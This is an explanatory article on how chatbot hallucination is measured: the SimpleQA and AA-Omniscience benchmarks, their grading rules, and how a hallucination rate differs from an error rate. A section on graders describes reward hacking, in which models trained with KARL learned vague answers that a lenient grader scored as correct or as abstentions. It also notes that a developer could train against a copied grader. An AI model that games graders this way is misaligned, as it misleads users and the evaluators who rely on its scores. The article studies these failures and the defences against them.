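# Comparing frontier chatbots on hallucination: metrics that separate wrong answers from abstentions

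## Why accuracy alone says little about hallucination

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes produce confident, plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for grading the responses. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. An invented answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero on this measure, although only the invented answer is misleading.

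### Two meanings of hallucination

Some writers use "hallucination" to mean a false statement about the world, such as a wrong date of birth. Others use it to mean a statement that a supplied document does not support, such as a figure in a summary that is missing from the original. A response can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who gives a model a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but contradicts the document.

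Bang and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the user's input or the model's training data, and they file errors about the world under "factuality". By this definition, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, even if the user asks after the 2024 Paris games have taken place. They prefer this definition because the truth about the world can be hard to settle, whereas a model's inputs and training text are fixed. But outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training text. Most benchmarks that compare leading chatbots on factual questions use the broader definition in OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025): "plausible but false statements generated by language models". From here on, hallucination means a false statement about the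 world.

The simplest test for such statements is a closed-book question, which the model must answer from memory, without web search, tools or supplied documents. One example from SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2024, is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, is Michio Sugeno. A model can give that name, give another name, or abstain, which means giving no answer, saying that it does not know, or saying that it needs more context.

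### What accuracy hides: two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI used SimpleQA to compare two of its own small models, the older o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On SimpleQA, o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's. The benchmark has 4,326 questions, so o4-mini gave fewer than a hundred more correct answers, but it also gave about 2,100 more wrong ones. An answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini had a little less than an even chance of being right, compared with about one in four for o4-mini.

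A later experiment suggests that o4-mini's original lead in accuracy came from its readiness to guess, not from knowing more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the same two models again. With the plain questions, the pattern held. The newer model gave 16.0% correct and 20.8% incorrect answers and left 63.2% of questions unanswered, against 20.6%, 76.8% and 2.6% for o4-mini. They then added an instruction to each question saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The newer model almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini scored 20.2%. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in both conditions.

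The guesses were also mostly wrong. Under the instruction, the newer model's abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points, while its correct answers rose by about 6 points and its wrong answers by about 56. The change raised the model's accuracy, but for most purposes it would have left a user worse off.

### Why models guess

The best-known account of this behaviour is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. Its argument has two steps, one about how models first learn and one about how developers grade them afterwards.

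A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word. But nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can't work out the date if it wasn't in the training text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. OpenAI compares this to training a program to label photographs of pets. The program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it determine a pet's birthday from a picture.

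The paper turns this intuition into a proof by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and sorting statements into valid ones and errors. The sorting test is an even mix of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because it assigns a probability to every statement: those above a cut-off (one divided by the number of possible errors) count as valid and the rest count as errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

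share of errors in what the model generates ≥ 2 × (share of statements it missorts) − (number of valid responses ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the responses above the cut-off with the share that those responses really have in the text it is learning to imitate. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

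A birthday missing from the training data illustrates the bound. The model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so the true date gets 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies the date as an error. It therefore misclassifies every true statement, and true statements make up half of the test. The bound doubles this one-half error rate to 1, then subtracts 2/364, the ratio of valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") to possible errors. Since δ is zero in this case, the model must err more than 99% of the time. This is consistent with random guessing, which is wrong in 364 cases out of 365.

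Another theorem gives a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern. After pretraining, the hallucination rate should be at least about as high as the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models make few mistakes about national capitals, which appear very often in the training text.

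The theorems set a lower bound on hallucination but leave much of the hallucination above it unexplained. For instance, models have often invented references to books and articles, even though publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. The theorems also don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be bad at imitating human text, which is the goal of pretraining.

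After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods. The second step of the argument is about why models still state falsehoods afterwards. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a Model B that differs only in guessing whenever it is unsure. Model B gets the higher score. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, so over time they will tend to select for guessing, even if nobody intends to.

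"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair reply that contains factual errors.

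In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of the time answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers and accuracy both fell for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while its wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%, going by the published scores. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this change, even though it removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers.

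OpenAI therefore argues that adding more hallucination tests will not be enough, because a good one has little effect against hundreds of accuracy-based tests that penalise models for admitting uncertainty. It wants the main benchmarks to change their scoring, with penalties for wrong answers tied to a confidence level stated in the question.

There is stronger evidence that accuracy scores reward guessing than that they have made models guess more. The review of benchmarks and the experiment with repeated answers both show the incentive, but neither measures how much of the guessing in current models arose because developers pursued accuracy scores. There are also signs that developers can resist the incentive. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA, while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards, and Anthropic's models were abstaining often a year earlier.

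### From SimpleQA to AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA itself revealed that earlier difference between companies. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark at OpenAI and described it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They used short questions with a single, stable answer. Because older trivia collections had become too easy, they kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong. They also graded abstentions separately, as "not attempted", to find out whether models "know what they know".

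The first SimpleQA results, published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, showed how little accuracy reveals about hallucination. Two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, had similarly low accuracy, with 5.1% and 8.6% of questions correct. But Claude 3 Haiku left three quarters of the questions unattempted and got 19.6% wrong, while GPT-4o mini attempted nearly all of them and got 90.5% wrong. Wei and colleagues suggested a score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer, but they let users choose its size, and many later reports of SimpleQA results gave only accuracy. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. No model in the 2024 paper reached 50% correct, and Gemini 3 Pro's 71% dates from February 2026, several generations of models ago.

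Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025, and the benchmark has largely taken over SimpleQA's role. The company's announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), repeats the diagnosis of Kalai and colleagues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the laboratories that train them, a reason to attempt every question. In the accompanying paper, also titled *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) adopted the penalty that SimpleQA's makers had proposed and set it at one point, so that a wrong answer cancels a right one. They replaced trivia with 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident.

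Of the 36 models in the first round, three gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% of questions, but it abstained more readily on questions it could not answer correctly, so it scored best once Jackson and colleagues subtracted the wrong answers.

One headline score has since changed in the way Kalai and colleagues had asked. For version 4.0 of its main index, which combines several benchmarks into a single ranking, Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge, and included AA-Omniscience among the replacements, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In October 2026 the company revised AA-Omniscience to remove questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, the results page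 for the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, still showed different models leading on different measures. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers), at 4%.

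## How questions are written and answers are graded

For AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original questions, and a separate model grades each response against the reference answer. People choose the sources, review the questions and set the grading rules. Those rules determine whether a vague or half-right response counts as a hallucination, so they affect a model's hallucination rate as well as its accuracy.

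### From a publication to a question

Jackson and colleagues drew the questions from official documentation, such as a programming language's manual, and from well-known primary and secondary sources in each field. An automated agent built on GPT-5 turned factual statements from these texts into questions with short, exact answers, such as a date, a name or a number. The benchmark treats the sources as correct, so a model's score measures its agreement with them.

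Every question has to state the form of its answer. For example, one question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke (the heat released by burning a given weight of it) in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

The agent also revised its own drafts. One draft was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have addressed that subject, so the agent narrowed the question to a 2020 decision of the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from several Commonwealth countries. In another draft, the agent asked which error occurs "in the example of super.prop". Readers could not identify the example without the page of JavaScript documentation it came from, so the agent instead described the operation, which is using JavaScript's delete operator on super.prop.

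The agent discarded drafts it could not repair. A question about how much the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity at a copper price of 70 cents per pound was too ambiguous. Another asked when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, which is a fact about the document, not the programming language. The ban on questions about documents is looser in law, where a question may refer to a particular section of a statute because lawyers need to know it.

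Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer. They tested each one on models from many leading laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult, though they do not state how many models had to fail. Filtering for difficulty tends to raise the share of faulty questions unless a reviewer catches them, because when a reference answer is wrong, well-informed models give a different answer and the question looks hard.

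Wei and colleagues had people write SimpleQA's questions and kept a question only if a second person, working independently, arrived at the same answer. They then had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. They reviewed the mismatches by hand, traced 28 of them to the questions themselves, and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was still faulty. Reputable sources disagreed on some answers, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Other questions had more than one right answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

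Jackson and colleagues published no such estimate for AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous and erroneous questions in the original set for version 1.1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A 3% fault rate would mean 90 faulty questions among the current 3,000. Gemini 4 Argon, whose hallucination rate Artificial Analysis put at 4%, gave at most about 120 wrong answers. For a model that seldom gives a wrong answer, faulty questions could account for a noticeable part of the measured rate.

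All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other languages or cultural settings. A high score on the law questions, for instance, may be weak evidence that a model knows Japanese law.

They also warn that using GPT-5 to draft, filter and revise the questions could favour models of the same family, if its phrasing suits them. They did not measure this effect, but any advantage was too small to put an OpenAI model ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus in the first round. For future versions, they suggest using several models to write the questions and a stronger check for duplicates.

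The age of the facts is a smaller concern. Jackson and colleagues estimated when each answer first became public and dated fewer than 2% of the answers to 2025. Models with older training data were therefore at little disadvantage at launch.

Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. It published 600 of the original 6,000 and a new sample with version 1.1. When it released that version, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Outside researchers can therefore use a public sample to estimate a model's overall result, although Jackson and colleagues considered their original sample too small for reliable results on single topics.

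### The instructions to the tested model

The tested model receives only the name of the topic, a narrower category and the question. The prompt instructs it to reply with just the answer and no explanation. It also instructs the model to say clearly if it does not know the answer or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

However, the prompt includes neither a confidence level nor the scoring rule, under which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. A model whose best guess has a 40% chance of being right gets no guidance on whether that counts as knowing. Two models with the same knowledge and the same awareness of its limits could therefore abstain at different rates.

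The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, one added instruction made gpt-5-thinking-mini abstain almost never. A model's abstention rate on AA-Omniscience could therefore be different under another prompt.

Asking for only the answer makes grading easier, because the grader does not have to search a long reply for it. It also discourages replies such as "probably 24.8, but check a current table", which a chatbot might well give in ordinary use.

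### The four grades

The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the response. It does not look anything up. It only judges how the response relates to the reference answer, and it returns a single letter that stands for one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the grades with the coal-coke question:

| Grade | Meaning | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer or is equivalent to it | "24.8" |
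| Partly correct | Accurate and nearly complete, but at the wrong level of detail | "25" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer or differs from it in meaning | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" |
| Not attempted | Gives no answer, for example because the model lacks the knowledge or needs more context | "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" |

The response "25" is accurate, because 24.8 rounds to 25, but it is only partly correct because the question asked for one decimal place. A partly correct response neither gains nor loses points in the net score, but it counts among the non-correct responses in the hallucination rate.

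A response of "24.9" would presumably be graded incorrect, even though it is closer to 24.8 than "25" is, because the grading rules require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. The difference in treatment is defensible because "25" is correct but less precise than requested, while "24.9" is wrong at the precision given.

The "not attempted" grade covers admissions of ignorance, refusals and empty responses, so it does not distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that declines to discuss the subject.

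The rules are lenient about form. A misspelt name is acceptable if it is clearly the same name. "San Francisco" is enough when the reference answer is "San Francisco, California", and "Michelle" is enough for the name of Barack Obama's wife. Code can use different variable names if it is equivalent. If the reference answer contains more than the question asks for, the response needs only the part that answers the question.

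### Borderline cases

The grading prompt also includes worked examples for the grader to follow. Several of them sit uneasily with the definitions or with one another:

| Question | Reference answer | Response | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version of NumPy (x.y.z) introduced a certain feature? | 1.5.0 | 1.5 | Incorrect |
| How many millions of dollars did Company X make in profit in 2024? | 28 | 28.1 million | Partly correct |
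| How much did Company Y earn in 2024? | 100 million | 100.2 million | Correct |
| How tall is Jason Wei in metres? | 1.73 m | 1.75 | Correct |
| Who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment? | Carl Ginet | The model is not aware of who did, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet | Not attempted |

In the case about NumPy, a software library for numerical work, the explanation in the prompt calls the response "correct but incomplete". That is close to the definition of partly correct, but the response is graded incorrect because a separate rule requires version numbers, section numbers and other identifiers to match exactly. One reason for such a rule is that 1.5.0 and 1.5.1 are different releases, and the question asked for all three parts. But programmers often write "1.5" for 1.5.0, and a model is penalized as much for the shortened number as for an invented one.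 The exact-match rule probably matters most in software and law, where answers are often identifiers.

The two company examples are harder to reconcile. Both 28.1 and 100.2 round to the reference answer and add a decimal place that it lacks. But 28.1 is graded partly correct because it provides more detail than necessary, while 100.2 is graded correct because it matches to the last significant figure. A grader could justify either grade for a new case of this kind. Extra detail does not always lower the grade, since in another worked example the reference answer is the acronym NAS, and a response that also spells it out is graded correct.

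The example about height seems to contain a mistake. It is meant to show that a response can omit the unit when the question already specifies metres. But in the example 1.75 counts as correct when the answer is 1.73, and the rule about significant figures should make it incorrect. A grader that followed the example literally would accept an error of two centimetres.

The same rules apply to every model, so these inconsistencies probably add more noise than bias. They could still affect models unequally, for instance if one model usually rounds figures and another adds decimals. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many responses fall into these borderline categories.

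The fake-barns case has wider consequences because it concerns the boundary between answering and abstaining. By definition, "not attempted" applies only when a response gives no answer. This response names both Ginet, who is correct, and Goldman, who is not, but it is graded "not attempted" because it includes a statement that the model does not know. It therefore receives neither credit for Ginet nor a penalty for Goldman. The examples do not show how to grade "Alvin Goldman, but I'm not certain", which commits to a name but expresses doubt.

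### How ambiguous answers can exploit a grader

SimpleQA grades hedged answers more strictly. Wei and colleagues illustrate its three grades with the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst and then adds Virgil van Dijk counts as incorrect, even with a caveat that van Dijk is not totally certain.

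The fake-barns response would probably be graded incorrect by this standard, because it offers Goldman as an alternative to Ginet. The same response could therefore count as an abstention on AA-Omniscience and a wrong answer on SimpleQA.

SimpleQA also lacks a grade for answers that are accurate but incomplete. Its definitions count them as "not attempted" if they do not contradict the reference answer, but its grader, a version of ChatGPT, was sometimes stricter. When Wei and colleagues had a third person answer the 1,000 questions, the grader marked some answers incorrect because they were incomplete, such as a year alone where the question asked for a month and year. AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade for such answers.

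Vague answers become a more serious problem when developers use a grader's scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more common. If the grader mistakenly gives high scores to flawed responses, such as vague ones, training can make those more common too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

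In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain. When they used a single language model to sort responses into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, the trained model drifted towards ambiguous responses. The grader could read such a response as correct if it happened to contain the right answer and as an expression of uncertainty if it did not, so the model avoided the penalty for a wrong answer.

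A calculation shows why this raises the score. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an incorrect answer loses a point, as in one of the training methods Gao and colleagues used for comparison. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right.

- A plain answer earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average.
- An abstention earns 0.
- An ambiguous answer earns p if the grader always gives it the benefit of the doubt, because it gains a point when the guess is right and loses nothing when the guess is wrong.

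With a 20% chance of being right, the plain answer averages −0.6 points and the ambiguous one +0.2. On average, the ambiguous answer scores higher than abstaining if the guess has any chance of being right, and higher than the plain answer if the model is less than certain. With a lenient grader, a penalty meant to train the model to abstain when unsure therefore trains it to be vague.

Gao and colleagues closed this loophole by grading in two stages. First, a fixed rule searches each response for phrases such as "I don't know". Any response that contains one counts as an abstention, whatever else it contains, so a model earns no credit for a correct answer accompanied by such a phrase. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then judges whether the remaining responses are correct. Gao and colleagues call this separation crucial, but they do not report how often ambiguous responses appeared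 without it.

The two-stage scheme also misgrades some responses, as two examples in the paper show. One question describes farmers who hunt the hawks that prey on their chickens, and asks which of four things would most likely happen next. A comparison model replied that the chicken population would likely increase, "but I don't know the exact outcome". This was graded as an abstention because it contained the phrase "I don't know", even though the prediction was not among the four options. The other question asks what type of database a certain library index is. The model trained with KARL described it as "often a bibliographic or index database", which was graded as correct. The response hedges and offers two alternatives, but it contains no phrase that the rule would detect.

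Under the fake-barns ruling in AA-Omniscience, much as in the first stage of KARL, a response that admits ignorance counts as an abstention even if it also names possible answers. If the grader applies the ruling consistently, a model cannot gain accuracy by adding several candidate answers to "I don't know". It can still lower its hallucination rate by putting "I don't know" before its weakest guesses, but it then loses credit for any that are right. This is mostly an improvement for users, because the guess comes with a warning.

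The KARL models learned to be ambiguous because the grader determined their rewards. AA-Omniscience is mainly a test, and most of its questions are secret. But its original grading prompt and a sample of its questions are public, so a developer could build a close copy of the grader and train against it. One partial safeguard is to use different graders for training and testing. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader in training and gpt-oss-20b in testing. A model that has learned to exploit the training grader then gains nothing on the test, unless the test grader has the same weakness.

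The main method of Zhang and colleagues also avoids the need to judge from a reply's wording whether the system abstained. The model always gives an answer, and a separate program withholds it if a confidence score falls below a chosen threshold.

### Checking the graders against people

The usual way to validate a grader is to have people grade some of the same responses. Jackson and colleagues did this with four candidates: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with the human grades, but they did not publish the agreement rate or how many responses people graded.

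They also ran the whole test ten times for a sample of models. The standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, so it would be less than half a point on the published scale. This shows that the scores are stable, but not that the grades are right, since a grader that misjudged version numbers the same way every time would also produce stable scores.

Wei and colleagues informally checked SimpleQA's grader by reading 100 responses it had marked correct, 100 marked incorrect and 100 marked not attempted. They disagreed with two of the 300 grades.

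The grader looks less reliable in their check of the questions. It marked 56 of the third person's 1,000 answers as incorrect, but 15 of those were acceptable. These mistakes affected only 1.5% of all the answers, but they made up more than a quarter of the "incorrect" grades because the third person made so few real errors. Similarly, as models improve and give fewer wrong answers, a small number of misjudged right ones can noticeably raise their measured hallucination rates. Today's graders are much stronger than the 2024 version of ChatGPT, so such mistakes should be rarer.

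A raw rate of agreement also doesn't account for how often people disagree with each other. Jung and Gonen (2026) accounted for this when they validated the grader for *PHANTOMBENCH*, a benchmark that asks models about invented terms. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided only whether a response was an abstention. Four people, one of them an author, made the same decision for 120 responses. For each person, Jung and Gonen checked whether that person or the grader agreed better with the other three people. The grader did at least as well in all four comparisons.

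This is good evidence that a model from the same family as AA-Omniscience's first grader can recognise an abstention about as reliably as a person can. However, the task was easier than AA-Omniscience's because the model did not have to decide whether answers were correct, partly correct or incorrect.

### Changes of grader

AA-Omniscience has had three graders in about a year. Artificial Analysis, which runs it, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the first half of 2026 because Google was retiring the older model. In August 2026 it switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It described Luna as more capable and said it chose the model for its strong agreement with human judgment (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

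The Artificial Analysis methodology describes this validation for only two other tests, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. Grading both requires only judging whether a response matches the official answer, so the published validation does not cover grading partly correct responses or recognizing abstentions.

The announcement also leaves the effect on AA-Omniscience unclear, because Artificial Analysis changed the graders of three tests and updated a fourth at the same time, and it gave no separate figure for AA-Omniscience. Together, the changes moved most models by less than a point on the company's main index, the Intelligence Index, and the leading models stayed the same. The largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

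A small change in the overall index could hide a large one in the hallucination rate. At the time, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of the index, and the hallucination rate (subtracted from 100%, so that higher is better) made up 4%. If nothing else had changed, the hallucination rate would have had to move by 25 percentage points to shift the index by one point. Nothing suggests that the real change was close to that large, but the index isn't sensitive enough to rule out a change of several points.

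The company applied the update to all the results on its site, so the switch does not distort comparisons between models there. But it affects comparisons over time, because a hallucination rate from the original paper and one from late 2026 come from different graders and different sets of questions.

The switch also gave OpenAI's models a second role in the benchmark, since GPT-5 had written the original questions. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, to reduce bias towards any one family of models, but AA-Omniscience has a single grader. Favouritism is less likely when comparing a short response with a reference answer than when judging the quality of a report, but it is still possible in borderline cases, where the rules support more than one grade.

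## The hallucination rate: wrong answers as a share of everything not correct

A model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience comes from a simple count of its grades. Jackson and colleagues define it as

H = i / (i + p + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct answers and a the number of questions not attempted. Correct answers do not enter the formula. The denominator contains only the questions the model failed, meaning those for which it gave no fully correct answer. The rate therefore answers a narrow question: when the model did not produce the right answer, how often did it give a wrong one?

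Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is the 20 wrong answers divided by the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 40%.

### Why a rate of 40% does not mean that 40% of answers are false

It is easy to read a hallucination rate of 40% as meaning that two in five of the model's answers are false. But the model in the example gave 70 answers, and only 20 of them were false. The same 20 wrong answers produce three different percentages, depending on the denominator:

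| Measure | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | All 100 questions | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts (100% minus precision when answering) | The 70 questions attempted | 29% |
| Hallucination rate | The 50 questions failed | 40% |

Researchers define "hallucination rate" in different ways. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a study of abstention on multiple-choice questions, defines it as wrong answers divided by all questions, which is the error rate in the table. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws its questions from a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them), also divides by all responses. Either rate will usually be lower than an AA-Omniscience rate for the same behaviour.

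Journalists have also had trouble with the denominator. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* correctly warned readers that the model's 91% rate did not mean that 91% of its answers were false. But The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* described the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts". That description leaves out abstentions, which also belong in the denominator. Taken literally, it would make the rate 100% for every model, because every incorrect attempt is a false response.

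### From the hallucination rate to the error rate

Anyone who knows a model's accuracy can convert its hallucination rate into an error rate. Out of N questions, the model fails N × (1 − accuracy). Multiplying by H gives the number of wrong answers, and dividing by N gives

error rate = H × (1 − accuracy)

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), it had the highest accuracy of any model so far, at 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%. It did not answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or about 37 questions.

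The net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones per 100 questions, gives an independent check. Jackson and colleagues' results page listed a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5, which matches 57 correct minus 37 incorrect. The other six questions in every 100 were abstentions or partly correct answers. Between 37% and 39% of the answers GPT-5.5 gave were therefore false, depending on how many of those six were abstentions.

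Skipping the conversion can lead to serious mistakes. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gave 1.51 confident falsehoods for every correct answer. But the 86 is per 100 questions the model didn't answer correctly, while the 57 is per 100 questions overall. Per 100 questions overall, GPT-5.5 gave 37 wrong answers and 57 correct ones, a ratio of 0.65.

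The article also assumed an accuracy of about 57% for two competing models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their real accuracy follows from their published hallucination rates and net scores. Since the net score (as a fraction) is accuracy minus error rate, substituting the formula above and rearranging gives

accuracy = (net score + H) / (1 + H)

For Claude Opus 4.7, this is (0.26 + 0.36) / 1.36, or 46%. The results for all three models are:

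| Model | Hallucination rate | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per correct answer | Same ratio in Live in the Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 20 | 57% | 37 | 0.65 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 26 | 46% | 20 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | 33 | 55% | 22 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The corrected ratios put Gemini slightly ahead of Claude, whereas the article put Claude well ahead. The two models' hallucination rates were 14 points apart, but their error rates differed by only two or three points. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, Gemini gave wrong answers to a larger share than Claude did, but it answered more questions correctly overall.

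### Learning more can raise the rate

Suppose the model with 50 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 abstentions is taught 15 facts that it previously admitted not knowing. It now has 65 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 15 abstentions. Its hallucination rate has risen from 40% (20 of 50 responses that were not correct) to 57% (20 of 35), although it gives the same number of wrong answers.

The user is no worse off, because the model gives no more wrong answers than before and correctly answers 15 questions on which it used to abstain. But turning an abstention into a correct answer always raises the hallucination rate, unless the model gives no wrong answers at all.

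The effect depends on which gaps the new knowledge fills:

| Change to the model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 40% |
| Learns 15 answers it used to withhold | 65 | 20 | 15 | 20% | 57% |
| Learns 15 answers it used to get wrong | 65 | 5 | 30 | 5% | 14% |
| Learns half of each | 75 | 10 | 15 | 10% | 40% |

In the last row, the model gives half as many wrong answers as before, but it also fails half as many questions, so its hallucination rate is still two in five.

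A model's hallucination rate can rise between versions because the new version guesses more, or because it has learned things that the old version admitted not knowing. The error rate helps to tell these apart. If it has also risen, the new version is giving more wrong answers. If it has stayed level or fallen, the hallucination rate rose because the total number of wrong answers and abstentions, which is its denominator, shrank.

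Removing questions that a model answers correctly does not change its hallucination rate. If a benchmark's makers dropped 25 of the first model's 50 correct answers as too easy, its accuracy would fall from 50% to 33% and its error rate would rise from 20% to 27%, but its hallucination rate would still be 40%. Artificial Analysis warns that most models have lower net scores on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience because easy questions were removed. That removal should have affected hallucination rates much less, but version 1.1 also contains new and corrected questions, so the rates from the two versions are still not comparable.

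### The rate can reverse the order of two models

Two models that each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions can have very different hallucination rates. If one gets 80 right and abstains on 10, its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. If the other gets 20 right and abstains on 70, its rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The first model's rate is four times as high, although it gives no more wrong answers than the second and four times as many correct ones.

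Ranking models by hallucination rate can even reverse their ranking by error rate. A model with 80 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 12 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 40%. One with 20 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 60 abstentions has a rate of 25%, although it gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

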